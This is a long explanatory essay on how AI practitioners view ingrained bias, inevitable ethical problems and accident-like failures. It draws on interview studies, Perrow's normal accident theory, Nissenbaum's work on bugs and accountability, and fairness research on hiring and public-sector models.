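# How AI practitioners see the ethical risks of their own systems: built-in bias, inevitable problems and accidents

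## Three beliefs about built-in ethical problems, and how they are studied

AI practitioners are people who build artificial intelligence systems as part of their work, such as developers, data scientists, engineers and applied researchers. Since about 2018, academics have interviewed and surveyed them about the ethical side of that work, which covers any harm a system can do to people, including unfair treatment, loss of privacy and physical injury. Many practitioners describe some of this harm as part of the technology. They say that every system is biased from the start, that certain ethical problems cannot be avoided, or that a particular harm was an accident nobody could have foreseen. Whether they are right matters to anyone deciding how much care to demand of them, because people cannot reasonably be expected to prevent unavoidable harm.

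Researchers define "practitioner" differently, so a product manager's opinion can count as evidence in one study and be excluded from another. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, counted anyone who develops AI products and services as part of their professional work, including university researchers. Pant, Hoda and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics in AI through the practitioner's view*, a review of 38 earlier studies, included only technical staff and left out managers. Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, also included people who market or sell AI.

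### The beliefs, with one example

Suppose a company builds a model that screens job applicants. Its developers train it on the résumés of people whom employers hired or rejected. The model then scores each new résumé, and recruiters read only the top fifth.

Ingrained bias is the belief that such a system carries unfairness from its data, its makers or its method, however careful the team is. A developer who holds it expects the screening model to favour men if past recruiters did, and expects another bias to appear once the team removes that one. An expert quoted by Pant and colleagues blamed the makers: "The machine will always have biases, always being created by a programmer". Malone-Gawu's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025), a dissertation based on interviews with nine practitioners, traces bias more broadly to historical inequities, design assumptions that leave people out, and organisations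 that put speed ahead of reflection.

An inevitability claim is a statement that an ethical problem, of any kind, could not have been or cannot be avoided. For the screening model, the problem might be privacy, since the model needs personal details to work, or it might be that nobody can tell a rejected applicant why the score was low. People who make such claims may still try to address the problem. One practitioner in the review by Pant and colleagues thought that every AI system has some ethical issues at first, but also described the steps the team takes to avoid or reduce them.

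An accident-like failure is a harm that practitioners attribute to complexity or chance rather than negligence or intent. For example, a software update might garble one town's postcode, causing the screening model to score everyone who lives there near zero. The team had tested the update, but not for this error. One of Orr and Davis's interviewees imagined a medical system whose error kills a patient, and rehearsed the defence that the team had done a safety analysis but missed the fault because the system was so complicated, and that "sometimes accidents happen". The idea is much older than machine learning, and the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" is a scholarly version of it.

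A person can hold one of these beliefs without the others. A developer might be sure that bias is ingrained and still refuse to call the postcode failure an accident, arguing that a simple check would have caught it.

### What "inevitable" can mean

A developer who says unfairness in a screening model is inevitable may mean that no possible system could avoid it, that no system built with current methods and data can avoid it, or that a team cannot avoid it with the time, money and incentives it has.

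If two applicants send in identical résumés but only one would do the job well, no model that reads only résumés can tell them apart, so even the best one will misjudge one of the two. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) use risk analysts' terms to separate stochastic uncertainty, the chance variation that never fully goes away, from epistemic uncertainty, which people can reduce by learning more. Where one ends and the other begins depends on what counts as the system, though. If both applicants did a day's trial work, part of what looked like chance would turn out to have been missing information.

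Claims about present methods and data are weaker. Amazon dropped a hiring model that marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club", and *Invisible Filters* (2025) attributes the fault to training on male-dominated hiring data. Nothing about hiring or computers required that result, and other records might not have produced it. But the problem did not end with that model or method. The same paper cites an experiment by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan in which large language models screening otherwise identical résumés put Black and female-associated names at a disadvantage.

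Other teams know how to test the model for such gaps but don't get round to it. "I have only got the afternoon", one interviewee told Orr and Davis about improving a piece of work. In several of the 161 studies that Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, practitioners complained that short deadlines left them with surface-level checks for bias. This kind of harm is inevitable only under a deadline that somebody has chosen, and a manager could prevent it by paying for another month of work. Interviewers can't tell whether a practitioner means "inevitable" in this sense unless they ask.

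The word "biased" also needs careful definition. One common rule for hiring treats an outcome as unfair if any group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If the screening model passes 20% of men and 17% of women, the ratio is 0.85, so the model satisfies the rule, but it would fail if the threshold were 0.9. Wilson and colleagues point out that the 0.8 figure rests on legal precedent and tradition, and that no evidence so far shows it marks unfairness better than 0.7 or 0.9 would. They also found that researchers who tested hiring tools for fairness gave no estimate of variability for 75% of their results, so readers cannot judge whether a gap between groups is more than chance. Almost any model will treat two groups a little differently in almost any batch of applicants, so the claim that every system is biased means little unless the speaker says how large a difference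 counts and by which measure.

### Some failure, and this failure

The forecast that some failure will occur across a large number of uses is easy to confuse with the claim that nobody could have prevented a particular failure. That claim is about a single event and how it came about.

Suppose the screening model makes one harmful error in 10,000 uses and employers use it 100,000 times. The expected number of errors is ten. If the errors are independent, the chance of no errors is (1 − 1/10,000)^100,000, or about 0.000045, so the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. A developer who said at launch that the model was bound to harm somebody would have been right.

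We can't infer the causes of the ten errors from the forecast, and they could all have had preventable causes. Six, for example, might have come from a file converter that drops the second page of long résumés, a bug that an afternoon of testing would have exposed. If the team had fixed the converter, six applicants would have had a fair reading and the expected number of errors would have fallen to four, but the chance of at least one error would still have been about 98%. The error rate would have to fall to about one in 144,000 for 100,000 uses to have an even chance of passing without harm. So a team can prevent most of its failures and still truthfully say that failure is inevitable.

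The errors may not be independent, since software errors often share a cause. If they came only in batches of ten, as when one bad update affects ten applicants together, the average would still be ten per 100,000 uses, but the chance of at least one error would drop to about 63%. Finding each cause would also be more worthwhile, because it would account for ten errors instead of one.

### How researchers collect the evidence

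Most of the evidence about what practitioners believe comes from semi-structured interviews, in which the researcher prepares topics and then follows up freely. In a typical study, Orr and Davis interviewed 21 people in Australia, seven each from companies, the public sector and universities, for an average of 48 minutes. They asked about each person's projects and daily routine, then about how fairness and ethics came into the work, and then about ethical issues in the wider field. They left "ethics" undefined to hear what the interviewees took it to mean.

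The analysis is done by coding, which means attaching short labels to passages of a transcript and grouping the labels into themes. A remark that "the old hiring records were skewed anyway" might get the label "blames the data", and several such labels might form a theme called "inherited bias". Orr and Davis picked out relevant passages together, drafted themes separately and agreed on a common set. Orr then coded all the interviews and Davis spot-checked the result.

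Asking practitioners to think aloud can reveal reasons that a survey misses. In 2022 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues surveyed practitioners and members of the public, asking them to choose between ethical values. One question concerned a film-streaming service that could make better recommendations by collecting more sensitive data, and the answers ranged from "definitely performance" to "definitely privacy". These answers didn't show why people chose them. Roberts and Zarrin spent half an hour with each of 11 practitioners, asking them to think aloud about three dilemmas. Most of them rarely argued from the survey's twelve values and instead appealed to the law, company policy or normal business practice, which the survey didn't include as options.

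An interview study can show that a view exists and how the people who hold it reason, but not how common the view is. If three of 21 interviewees (14%) called bias inevitable, the true share among all practitioners could be anywhere from about 3% to 36% even if the sample were random, and these samples are not random.

Surveys reach more people and allow comparisons between groups, but their questions are fixed. Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, tested their questionnaire on members of their research group, outside developers and 150 paid respondents before finalising it. Unlike Orr and Davis, they gave respondents a definition of an ethical concern and a list of issues, which made the answers comparable but also steered them. The 217 software practitioners in the final sample came through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and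 for the second round the researchers sought out women, people of colour and respondents from the Global South. This let them show that practitioners from marginalised groups reported ethical concerns more often. It also makes the sample's overall percentages unrepresentative of the software industry, since about a third of the respondents live in Africa.

Literature reviews pool such studies, usually by coding the published findings as if they were transcripts. They show how widely a view recurs across countries and kinds of work, but the number of papers that mention a view does not measure how common it is. Reviews also lose context. For example, the review by Pant and colleagues presents the remark "sometimes accidents happen" as a comment on the limits of AI systems, and omits that the speaker was defending a fictional team in a hypothetical case involving a death.

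### Weak points of the evidence

Nearly all these studies depend on volunteers. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about the value of research with human subjects and interviewed 17 of them. They warn that the interviewees were probably already engaged with such research. The ten interviewees in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) were survey respondents who had chosen to leave an email address. People with no interest in ethics, or with something to hide, presumably did not leave one.

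The samples are also small and mostly Western and male. About 75% of the people Orr and Davis interviewed were men, and about 85% were white. In *We are not Future-ready* (2025), an interview study of AI developers in Europe, 12% of the participants were women, compared with an estimated 29% of people working in AI. Only nine of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included participants from Asia.

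Employers' secrecy is a bigger problem for this subject than for most. Interviewees were often reluctant to give Orr and Davis specifics about their systems, and researchers keep their descriptions vague to protect their sources. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), for instance, describes employers, job titles and technologies only in general terms. These precautions are sensible, but readers have no test records or internal warnings against which to check a claim that a failure was unforeseeable.

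Participants may also want to look good. *We are not Future-ready* concedes that sending participants the questions in advance may have encouraged socially desirable answers. An anonymous survey reduces the problem without removing it, as *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (2025) acknowledges of its own respondents. This wish could influence answers about the three beliefs in either direction. Saying "Nobody could have known" clears the speaker of blame, while "All systems are biased, including ours" can sound candid and does the speaker little harm if everyone else's system is biased too.

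Finally, people do not always act as they say. In an influential hiring study, the sociologists Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian sent young men with invented résumés to apply for 350 entry-level jobs in Milwaukee, and months later had the same employers questioned by telephone. According to Princeton University's *Employers not as open to hiring ex-cons as they claim*, more than 60% of the employers said they were likely to hire someone with a drug conviction. Of the applicants who appeared to have one, 17% of the white men and 5% of the black men were called back. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because an employer who is willing to hire an applicant may still prefer another.

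The study's other finding, that an employer's answer did not predict that employer's conduct, is less certain. Brauer, Day and Hammond reanalysed the data in *Do Employers "Walk the Talk" After All?* and concluded that the study was too small to rule out a strong link between answers and conduct. What practitioners say about inevitable harm may therefore be a decent guide to which of them take more care, but a poor guide to how much care they take. Watching them at work would tell us more, but few researchers have done so. Among their 161 studies, Deng and colleagues found three that used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people on the job, and two that ran controlled experiments.

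## 1980 to 2015: theories of bias, bugs and accidents in complex systems

When practitioners call a harm inevitable, blame a bug or say that every system is biased, they are repeating ideas that researchers worked out decades earlier, often for a different purpose. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that certain accidents are unavoidable and that some systems should therefore not be run at all. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that programmers were escaping blame by treating bugs as a fact of nature. The same year, she and Batya Friedman described how unfair bias gets into computer systems. Computer scientists had known since a 1980 paper by Tom Mitchell that a learning program needs a different kind of bias to work at all.

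### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Normal accident theory grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) starts from the premise that designs, equipment, procedures and operators all fail sometimes. Engineers therefore add backups and alarms, which usually stop a failure from doing harm. But occasionally two or more small failures combine in a way nobody imagined and defeat the safeguards.

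Perrow thought two properties make a system prone to such accidents. One is interactive complexity, where parts can affect each other in ways the operators did not plan and cannot readily see. In a chemical plant, waste heat from a late stage may warm an earlier one, so a fault can travel backwards through the process. An assembly line is more "linear", because a fault in the middle affects only later steps, in plain view. The other property is tight coupling, where one event quickly causes the next and leaves people little slack to step in. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can teach an absent lecturer's class and a dean can reverse a bad decision.

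The two properties form a grid:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

Perrow expected normal accidents, which he also called system accidents, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A dam can also fail catastrophically, but engineers can understand what went wrong because a component broke.

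Failures in complex systems are hard to foresee because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 parts have 45 pairs and 40 parts have 780. If a dangerous combination requires four parts to fail, there are 210 possible combinations with 10 parts and 91,390 with 40. Testing all 91,390 at a rate of one an hour, nonstop, would take more than ten years, and a power plant has many thousands of parts. These figures are upper limits, because most parts of most systems cannot affect each other. Forty machines in a row, each feeding only the next, have 39 links. Designers can therefore reduce complexity without removing parts by keeping subsystems separate.

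The accident at Three Mile Island required four failures. First, the pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators, which carried heat away from the reactor. Second, maintenance workers had left valves closed in the backup pumps' pipes, so those pumps started but no water got through. Third, a relief valve opened as pressure rose and then stuck open. Fourth, a newly installed indicator light misled the operators. It showed that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but they took it to mean that the valve had closed.

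Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Pockets of steam made the water level look high, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, as they had been trained to do. About two hours in, a newly arrived colleague worked out what was wrong. Over half of the core melted, and all of it could have melted without this diagnosis. Three of the four failures had happened before, and according to Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001), the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone.

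The faulty light was itself a safety device. Every safeguard is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. Adding two backups to a system of 10 parts raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 66. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that the builders had added late for safety came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Tests of a new safety system helped to cause the Chernobyl disaster 20 years later. Many safeguards still prevent more accidents than they cause, but Perrow offered no formula for telling in advance which ones will.

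Perrow called accidents "normal" because of the structure of the system, not because they happen often. He compared them to death, which is normal although each of us dies only once. He also thought that few accidents qualified. In 2000 a review of *Normal Accidents* in *MIT Technology Review* said that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle and the Exxon Valdez oil spill had borne out his warnings perfectly. Perrow disagreed in *Accidents, Normal*, arguing that none of the four was truly a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes and all four were avoidable. In a pure system accident, nobody is under pressure to produce and nobody does anything seriously wrong. A developer who skips a test to meet a deadline therefore can't use the theory as an excuse.

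Perrow thought normal accidents were inevitable, but not that people should therefore put up with them. He weighed each technology's potential for catastrophe against its benefits and the available alternatives. He concluded that nuclear weapons and nuclear power should be abandoned, some marine transport and DNA research restricted, and chemical plants and aircraft kept but improved. If trying harder cannot make a system safe, the people in charge can still redesign it, run it on a smaller scale, move it away from cities or shut it down. By this reasoning, a practitioner who says a system will inevitably cause grave harm has given a reason not to deploy it.

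### Objections to the theory

From the 1980s, researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that ran dangerous systems for years with very few serious accidents. Their work became known as high reliability theory. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) list traits these organisations share, including redundancy, constant training (often in simulators) and a culture that keeps people alert to possible accidents.

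These findings challenged one of Perrow's main arguments. He held that tightly coupled systems need central control, because there is no time to consult, while complex systems need people on the spot to be free to decide, because only those nearest a strange fault can make sense of it. In his view, an organisation could not easily have both. Carrier crews seemed to combine them, since their leaders set the goals and training but even a junior sailor could halt a landing.

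The best-known reply came from the political scientist Scott Sagan, who examined the US nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of near misses behind a safety record that had looked like a success for high reliability. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal for war instead, and pilots went to their nuclear-armed fighters before somebody stopped them. A good safety record may therefore be partly due to luck, and when disasters are very rare, a few decades without one is too short a period to show how much.

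Another objection, described by Williams and Yampolskiy, comes from Shrivastava and colleagues, who tried to reconcile the two theories. They remarked that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" if the accident is likely to come long after the system has been retired. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year. Over 30 years the chance is about 3%, and its owners may reasonably call it safe. But if 400 such plants run for 30 years, the expected number of accidents is 12. So the objection is more convincing for the manager of one plant than for a government that licenses hundreds.

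Perrow's concepts are also hard to measure. He placed systems on the grid by judgement, and a plant that has had no accidents does not refute a theory that predicts one eventually. Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker did find ways to measure complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry, and Perrow said their results supported and even extended his theory. The evidence from computers was more mixed. Many systems failed when their clocks reached the year 2000, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought, though he gave much of the credit to the repairs people had made beforehand.

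The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that accidents come from inadequate control. In a safe system, the machinery, operators, managers and regulators keep the system's behaviour within certain limits. Accidents happen when somebody leaves out a necessary limit or fails to enforce it. She agrees with Perrow that an accident can happen even when every part works as specified. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software registered the jolt of its unfolding legs as touchdown and shut off the engines. The software followed its requirements, but nobody had required it to ignore the jolt. Unlike Perrow, Leveson thinks engineers can design against such accidents, and she built a method of hazard analysis on that idea.

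Her approach does not require designers to foresee every combination of failures. The designers of Three Mile Island could have required that operators always be able to see how much water covered the core. The plant had no instrument that measured this directly, and one would have helped no matter which faults had let the water out. A defender of Perrow can answer that somebody has to think of the requirement first, and the plant's designers had not imagined that steam pockets could mislead the operators.

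That answer is most convincing for new technologies, whose dangers nobody has yet seen, but it is weak for many famous disasters. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of research into catastrophes to argue that people inside the organisations involved usually knew of the hazards but did not act on them. Before Challenger exploded in 1986, for instance, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the rubber seals might fail.

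Hindsight makes such warnings look clearer than they were. Perrow's example was a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia. Government inspectors declared it very safe shortly before a gas leak in 1985, then returned after the leak and called it an accident waiting to happen. He also pointed out that investigators who find two suspicious conditions after an accident do not check how many other plants have the same conditions but have had no accident. To judge whether developers could have foreseen a failure, we need to know what they knew at the time and how many similar warnings were not followed by a failure.

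### Bugs and accountability

In "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996), Nissenbaum examined why so often nobody answers for harm from computers. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, she held that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault in doing so. They are accountable if they step forward to answer for it. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, killing several of them.

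She named four barriers to accountability. One of them, many hands, is the difficulty of finding out who caused a harm when many people contributed to the system. A company may have no single person in charge of all decisions, and its programmers write separate modules that depend on other companies' software. The fault may also lie in the hardware. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up shortly after its first launch in 1996 because of guidance software reused from an older rocket, and no individual was held directly responsible.

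The computer as scapegoat is the habit of blaming the machine. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The bullet helps cause the death but intends nothing, so the blame has to go to a person. Ownership without liability means software companies keep the rights to their products while disclaiming responsibility for the damage the products do, typically in licence terms that customers accept by opening the package or clicking a button.

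Bugs, the remaining barrier, matter most for the claim that problems are inevitable. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) explain in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that Nissenbaum used "bug" broadly, for errors in modelling and design as well as in code. Programmers described bugs as "inevitable" and "natural hazards of any substantial system". If nobody can prevent a bug, nobody is at fault for it, so one of Feinberg's two conditions for blame is not met. The public then accepts the harm as the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable".

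Nissenbaum did not deny that large programs contain errors, but she objected to concluding that nobody is to blame for a particular one. The Therac-25 shows the flaw in that reasoning. If an operator selected the wrong kind of beam and corrected the entry within a few seconds, the machine could fire a very strong beam without the hardware that should have spread it out. An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same error but hurt nobody, because separate electrical and mechanical locks kept the beam off. The manufacturer left those locks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. Perhaps no programmer could have guaranteed error-free code, but people at the company had decided to let patients' safety depend on the software.

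Accepting bugs as inevitable also weakens the incentive to prevent them. A company that expects no blame for errors gains little by paying for more testing, so more errors remain, which makes bugs seem inevitable. Donald Gotterbarn complained in a 2001 essay, reprinted in Weckert's *Computer Ethics* (2007), that programmers who spoke of "finding" a bug drew attention away from how it got there. A 1991 telephone failure in the United States began when engineers changed three lines in a program of several million and did not test the change because it looked insignificant.

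Gotterbarn also saw developers using Perrow's idea as an excuse. He wrote that, as a last resort, they could appeal to the system's complexity and speak of an "inevitable or normal accident". He criticised Leveson for concluding that too many people had been involved in the Therac-25 to assign responsibility. He argued that sharing responsibility does not reduce each person's responsibility, so one person's failure does not excuse the others. That seems right as a matter of ethics, though a court or an employer must still decide what penalty each person should face.

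Nissenbaum wanted to separate avoidable bugs from those that remain despite good work. She proposed a standard of care, an agreed list of what competent developers do, such as testing, documentation and independent review. Developers who followed it could truthfully say they had done their best, and those who did not would be to blame. She also wanted strict liability for some software, which would make producers pay for the harm it causes even when they are not at fault. Victims would then be compensated for unavoidable errors too, and producers would have a reason to look for errors that were avoidable after all.

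The line between inevitable and negligent errors moves over time. Cooper and colleagues note that new debugging tools can turn an "inevitable" error into a negligent one. Machine learning has also moved the line the other way, since a model that learns from data will usually misclassify some cases even if its builders make no mistake. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program for detecting skin cancer that its developers expect to be right 94% of the time. In 10,000 cases it should make about 600 errors, and the developers can call each of them expected. But they can't excuse 900 errors this way, because chance is no longer a plausible explanation, and somebody has to find out whether the patients have changed or the developers tested the program badly.

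### Unfair bias and inductive bias

In "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996), Friedman and Nissenbaum used examples from a survey of 17 systems to explain how bias arises. They called a computer system biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some people in favour of others. By this definition, a program that refuses credit to people who never repay their debts is not biased, because its discrimination is not unfair. A random glitch that ruins one customer's credit rating is unfair, but it does not count as bias because it is not systematic. A difference in how a system treats two groups is therefore not enough to make it biased.

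They distinguished three kinds of bias by origin. Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the people who commission and build the system, and it can enter unintentionally. In one experiment they cite, Charles Huff and Joel Cooper asked teachers to design educational software for boys, for girls or for "students". The programs for "students" closely resembled those for boys.

Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology or from how designers turn a human matter into a computation. Airline reservation systems could show a travel agent only a few flights at a time, and agents mostly booked from the first screen, so airlines on later screens lost business. Some flights had to come first, but the designers could have varied which airline's flights those were.

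Emergent bias appears only after people start to use a system, when the users or their circumstances no longer match what the designers assumed. Friedman and Nissenbaum's example was the American programme that assigns new doctors to hospitals. It began in the early 1950s, when few women studied medicine. Later, more medical students married each other, and the procedure worked badly for couples who wanted jobs in the same area, although nobody had changed it to their disadvantage.

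The belief that bias is ingrained draws on all three kinds of bias, but they call for different remedies. Developers can look for pre-existing bias in the records and in their own assumptions, and they can often remove technical bias by choosing another design. Emergent bias is the hardest to rule out at launch because it depends on later events. Someone can still check for it regularly and correct the system, as the organisers of the matching programme eventually did for couples. Friedman and Nissenbaum wanted systems to be judged on freedom from bias as well as reliability and accuracy, which makes sense only if designers can reduce bias.

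Inductive bias is a technical term with no moral meaning. In "The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations" (1980), Mitchell defined bias as any basis for preferring one general rule over another, other than agreement with the program's training examples. He showed that a program without such a preference could not generalize beyond those examples.

For example, suppose a hiring program uses three yes-or-no facts about each applicant: whether the person has a degree, experience and a reference. That makes 2³ = 8 kinds of applicant. A rule can accept or reject each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If the program is given past decisions about five of the eight kinds, eight rules fit those decisions, because each of the three remaining kinds could be accepted or rejected. For each remaining kind, four of the eight rules accept it and four reject it, so the past decisions give the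 program no basis for choosing.

Without an assumption, the program could only look up old cases. Suppose employers accepted three kinds of applicant with degrees, rejected people who had experience and a reference but no degree, and rejected people with none of the three. If the program assumes that a single fact decides the outcome, the only rule that fits is to accept everyone with a degree. It can then classify the three kinds of applicant it has never seen, though the assumption may be wrong.

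The claim that "all machine learning is biased" is true in Mitchell's sense, but this has no bearing on whether a particular system treats people unfairly. A bias in Mitchell's sense can still lead to unfair treatment. If one group has had less chance to go to university, the rule about degrees may exclude many of its members who could do the job. Mitchell's argument shows that the developers had to assume something, but not that they had to choose this rule, since seven others fitted the same records. Cooper and colleagues give a similar example from practice. Developers who assume a straight-line relationship in their data rule out every other pattern. If they leave that assumption unstated, they can later pass off its effects as an unavoidable bug.

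## 2016 to 2019: practitioners describe bias as built in, and mathematics tests the belief

Three cases made biased software a public issue. In May 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that scores how likely American defendants are to commit another crime, was biased against black people. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial programs for analysing faces were least accurate for darker-skinned women. That same year, the press reported that Amazon had dropped a hiring model that marked down women's résumés.

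Around the same time, researchers began to interview the people who build such systems. Few of them called bias inevitable. Most described specific biases with specific causes, and some had found ways to deal with them. Meanwhile, statisticians proved that several reasonable definitions of fairness usually cannot all be met at once. This proof supports part of the belief that bias is built in, though a smaller part than it may seem.

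### Builders of government systems

*Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (2018), by Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, was the earliest of the interview studies. In late 2016 they interviewed 27 people in five countries outside the United States, for 40 to 60 minutes each. The participants built, managed or supplied machine learning systems for public bodies such as tax offices, police forces and justice ministries. Public bodies often forbid recordings, so the interviewer took detailed notes and typed them up the same day. If a participant had not thought about the job in terms of fairness, the interviewer asked whether anything surprising had happened with a model, which worked well for learning about failures.

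These practitioners treated bias mainly as a question of which data to use. None of them put legally forbidden characteristics into a model, and some also left out permitted ones. The lead modeller at one tax agency kept an informal list of variables to avoid, including age and location, though both were legal. A modeller at a justice ministry left out home addresses because they were a "proxy for social deprivation".

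The justice modeller also left out race, and a foreign academic had asked why, since race predicted reoffending so well. The modeller answered that the records show convictions, not offences. If police and courts convict members of one group more readily, a model trained on convictions will rate that group as more dangerous. When officials act on the ratings, they skew the next set of records further. Leaving out race was only a partial remedy for this ingrained bias, because the model was still learning to predict convictions and other variables can stand in for race.

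A police modeller described how easily such a loop can start. The force had hardly any reports of human trafficking until somebody followed up a tip-off about car washes. After that, the model predicted trafficking only at car washes, so the force had built "models that tell us where car washes are". The predictions reflected where officers had looked, and no one had to be prejudiced for this to happen. Another model predicted that children would go missing at 10 pm, because one mother called whenever her child was out after that hour, then called back half an hour later to say all was well. The modeller removed her calls by hand.

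In a large city, police patrols changed the pattern of crime that a model had learned, and its accuracy collapsed in the first four weeks of the trial. The team began retraining the model every two or three weeks and added data on where officers had gone and what they had done. By the third update its predictions were improving. All of these people had found a fault caused by how they gathered data, and most had acted on it. Veale and colleagues concluded that researchers should not assume such practitioners are naive about fairness.

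A data analyst in Finland was more dismissive, saying that a system has its risks, "but no one is going to die because of it". The analyst was one of eight people interviewed for *Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019), by Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, but the remark is often attributed to Veale's participants, including by Pant and colleagues. The analyst was working on a statistical tool for detecting social marginalisation and had just said that it could do harm by affecting how a region distributes its funds and by leading a school to take useless action.

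Vakkuri and colleagues took the remark as a sign that developers counted only physical harm. The same analyst told them, "I aim to make error free software". In the three healthcare projects studied, developers had established ways to prevent coding errors and felt responsible for doing so. They could also imagine their systems causing social harm, but they had no method for addressing it and were not formally required to try. In such a workplace, social harm can seem unavoidable just because nobody has been given the task of preventing it.

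### Product teams in industry

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, studied commercial products such as chatbots, image captioning, speech recognition and essay scoring. They interviewed 35 people from 25 teams at 10 large companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners to see how common the same problems were. They sought some interviewees on teams whose products had been in the news for unfairness, and they acknowledge that the people who agreed may have been unusually keen to fix unfairness. Many others declined, often because they feared their company's name would reach the press.

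In the main round of interviews, the researchers asked people to recall a time when their team had found a fairness problem, and then to imagine returning to that moment with an oracle that could answer any question. Their requests showed what they had been missing. One manager of a translation system wanted a hundred more examples of an error, because colleagues would then accept that it was worth fixing.

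Many teams did not know which groups of people to check. One technical director said that developers usually think of ethnicity and gender first, but for software that marks essays, the important difference may be whether the writer is a native speaker. A developer of image captioning had received complaints that the system recognised celebrities from some countries but misidentified major celebrities from others. Adding more photographs was harder than it sounded because nobody on the team knew what the Taiwanese celebrities looked like. "But, Beyoncé, I know what she looks like", the developer said. This bias came from the makers' ignorance, which somebody from Taiwan could have helped to correct.

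Other teams knew which groups to compare but not which users belonged to them. School and district policies and privacy law usually prevent American companies from collecting pupils' race or gender, which makes it hard to find out whether their software treats pupils fairly. Demographic figures for a whole school were little help to one team, because perhaps only the gifted pupils used its product. A team working on automated hiring built a program to guess applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but decided not to use it, partly because it was buggy. Some interviewees also feared that such guesses would introduce new biases.

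As a result, teams often learned of unfairness from angry customers. One engineer said you release the model and then find out "if someone raises hell online". In the survey, 51% said it was very or extremely accurate that their team often discovered serious problems only after release, despite testing with users. Interviewees contrasted this with security, where their teams searched for risks in advance. Their companies were evidently able to look for problems before launch, but had not made it a priority for fairness. Only 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness at least a lot of priority, and 36% said it gave none.

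One set of survey answers comes close to measuring the belief in ingrained bias. Holstein and colleagues asked 63% of their respondents, about 168 people, whether their team had ever found a possible fairness problem in its products. Nearly half (49%) said it had, and 55% of the rest thought that undetected problems probably or definitely existed. About 77% of those asked had therefore either found a possible fairness problem in their own products or thought one was probably there. But a person can expect a problem without thinking it unavoidable. Only 20% of the roughly 70 respondents asked about testing firmly agreed that their team ran automated fairness tests, so the others had good reason to suspect they had missed something.

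When teams found a problem, they could sometimes remove the harm without fixing the model. One image captioner kept labelling female doctors as nurses, which the team traced to an imbalance in its training data. They replaced both words with "healthcare professional". This made the captions vaguer, and the model presumably still associated women with nursing, but users no longer saw the bias. In the survey, 40% said they had tried designs of this kind, which limit the worst harm a wrong answer can do.

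Other fixes were harder. One search team wanted to change the image results for "CEO", which showed mostly white men, but in tests many users thought it unethical for the company to manipulate them. Some developers delayed changes because they feared side effects, and one complained of waiting two weeks to learn whether new data had helped.

One interviewee, a technical director, said that machine learning assumes the future will resemble the past, and that a developer who wants a different future has to ask whether it is right to choose one for everybody else. This is a real difficulty with learning from records, but it concerns what people should want from a system and does not show that they are unable to change it.

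### The claim that systems will always be biased

According to Pant and colleagues, participants in three studies believed that AI systems will always have biases because humans create them. All three studies provide less support for this view than that summary suggests.

In *AI Management* (2019), Addis and Kutar quote an interviewee who said the machine "will always have biases" because "the programmer has prejudices". They interviewed six people in March and April 2019, including privacy lawyers, data protection consultants and machine learning experts, about how British organisations were dealing with data protection law and AI. They present the remark about bias as one participant's opinion and contrast it with suggestions from the interviews that audits, internal controls and human oversight could make outcomes fairer. They do not give the speaker's job, so the speaker may not build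 AI.

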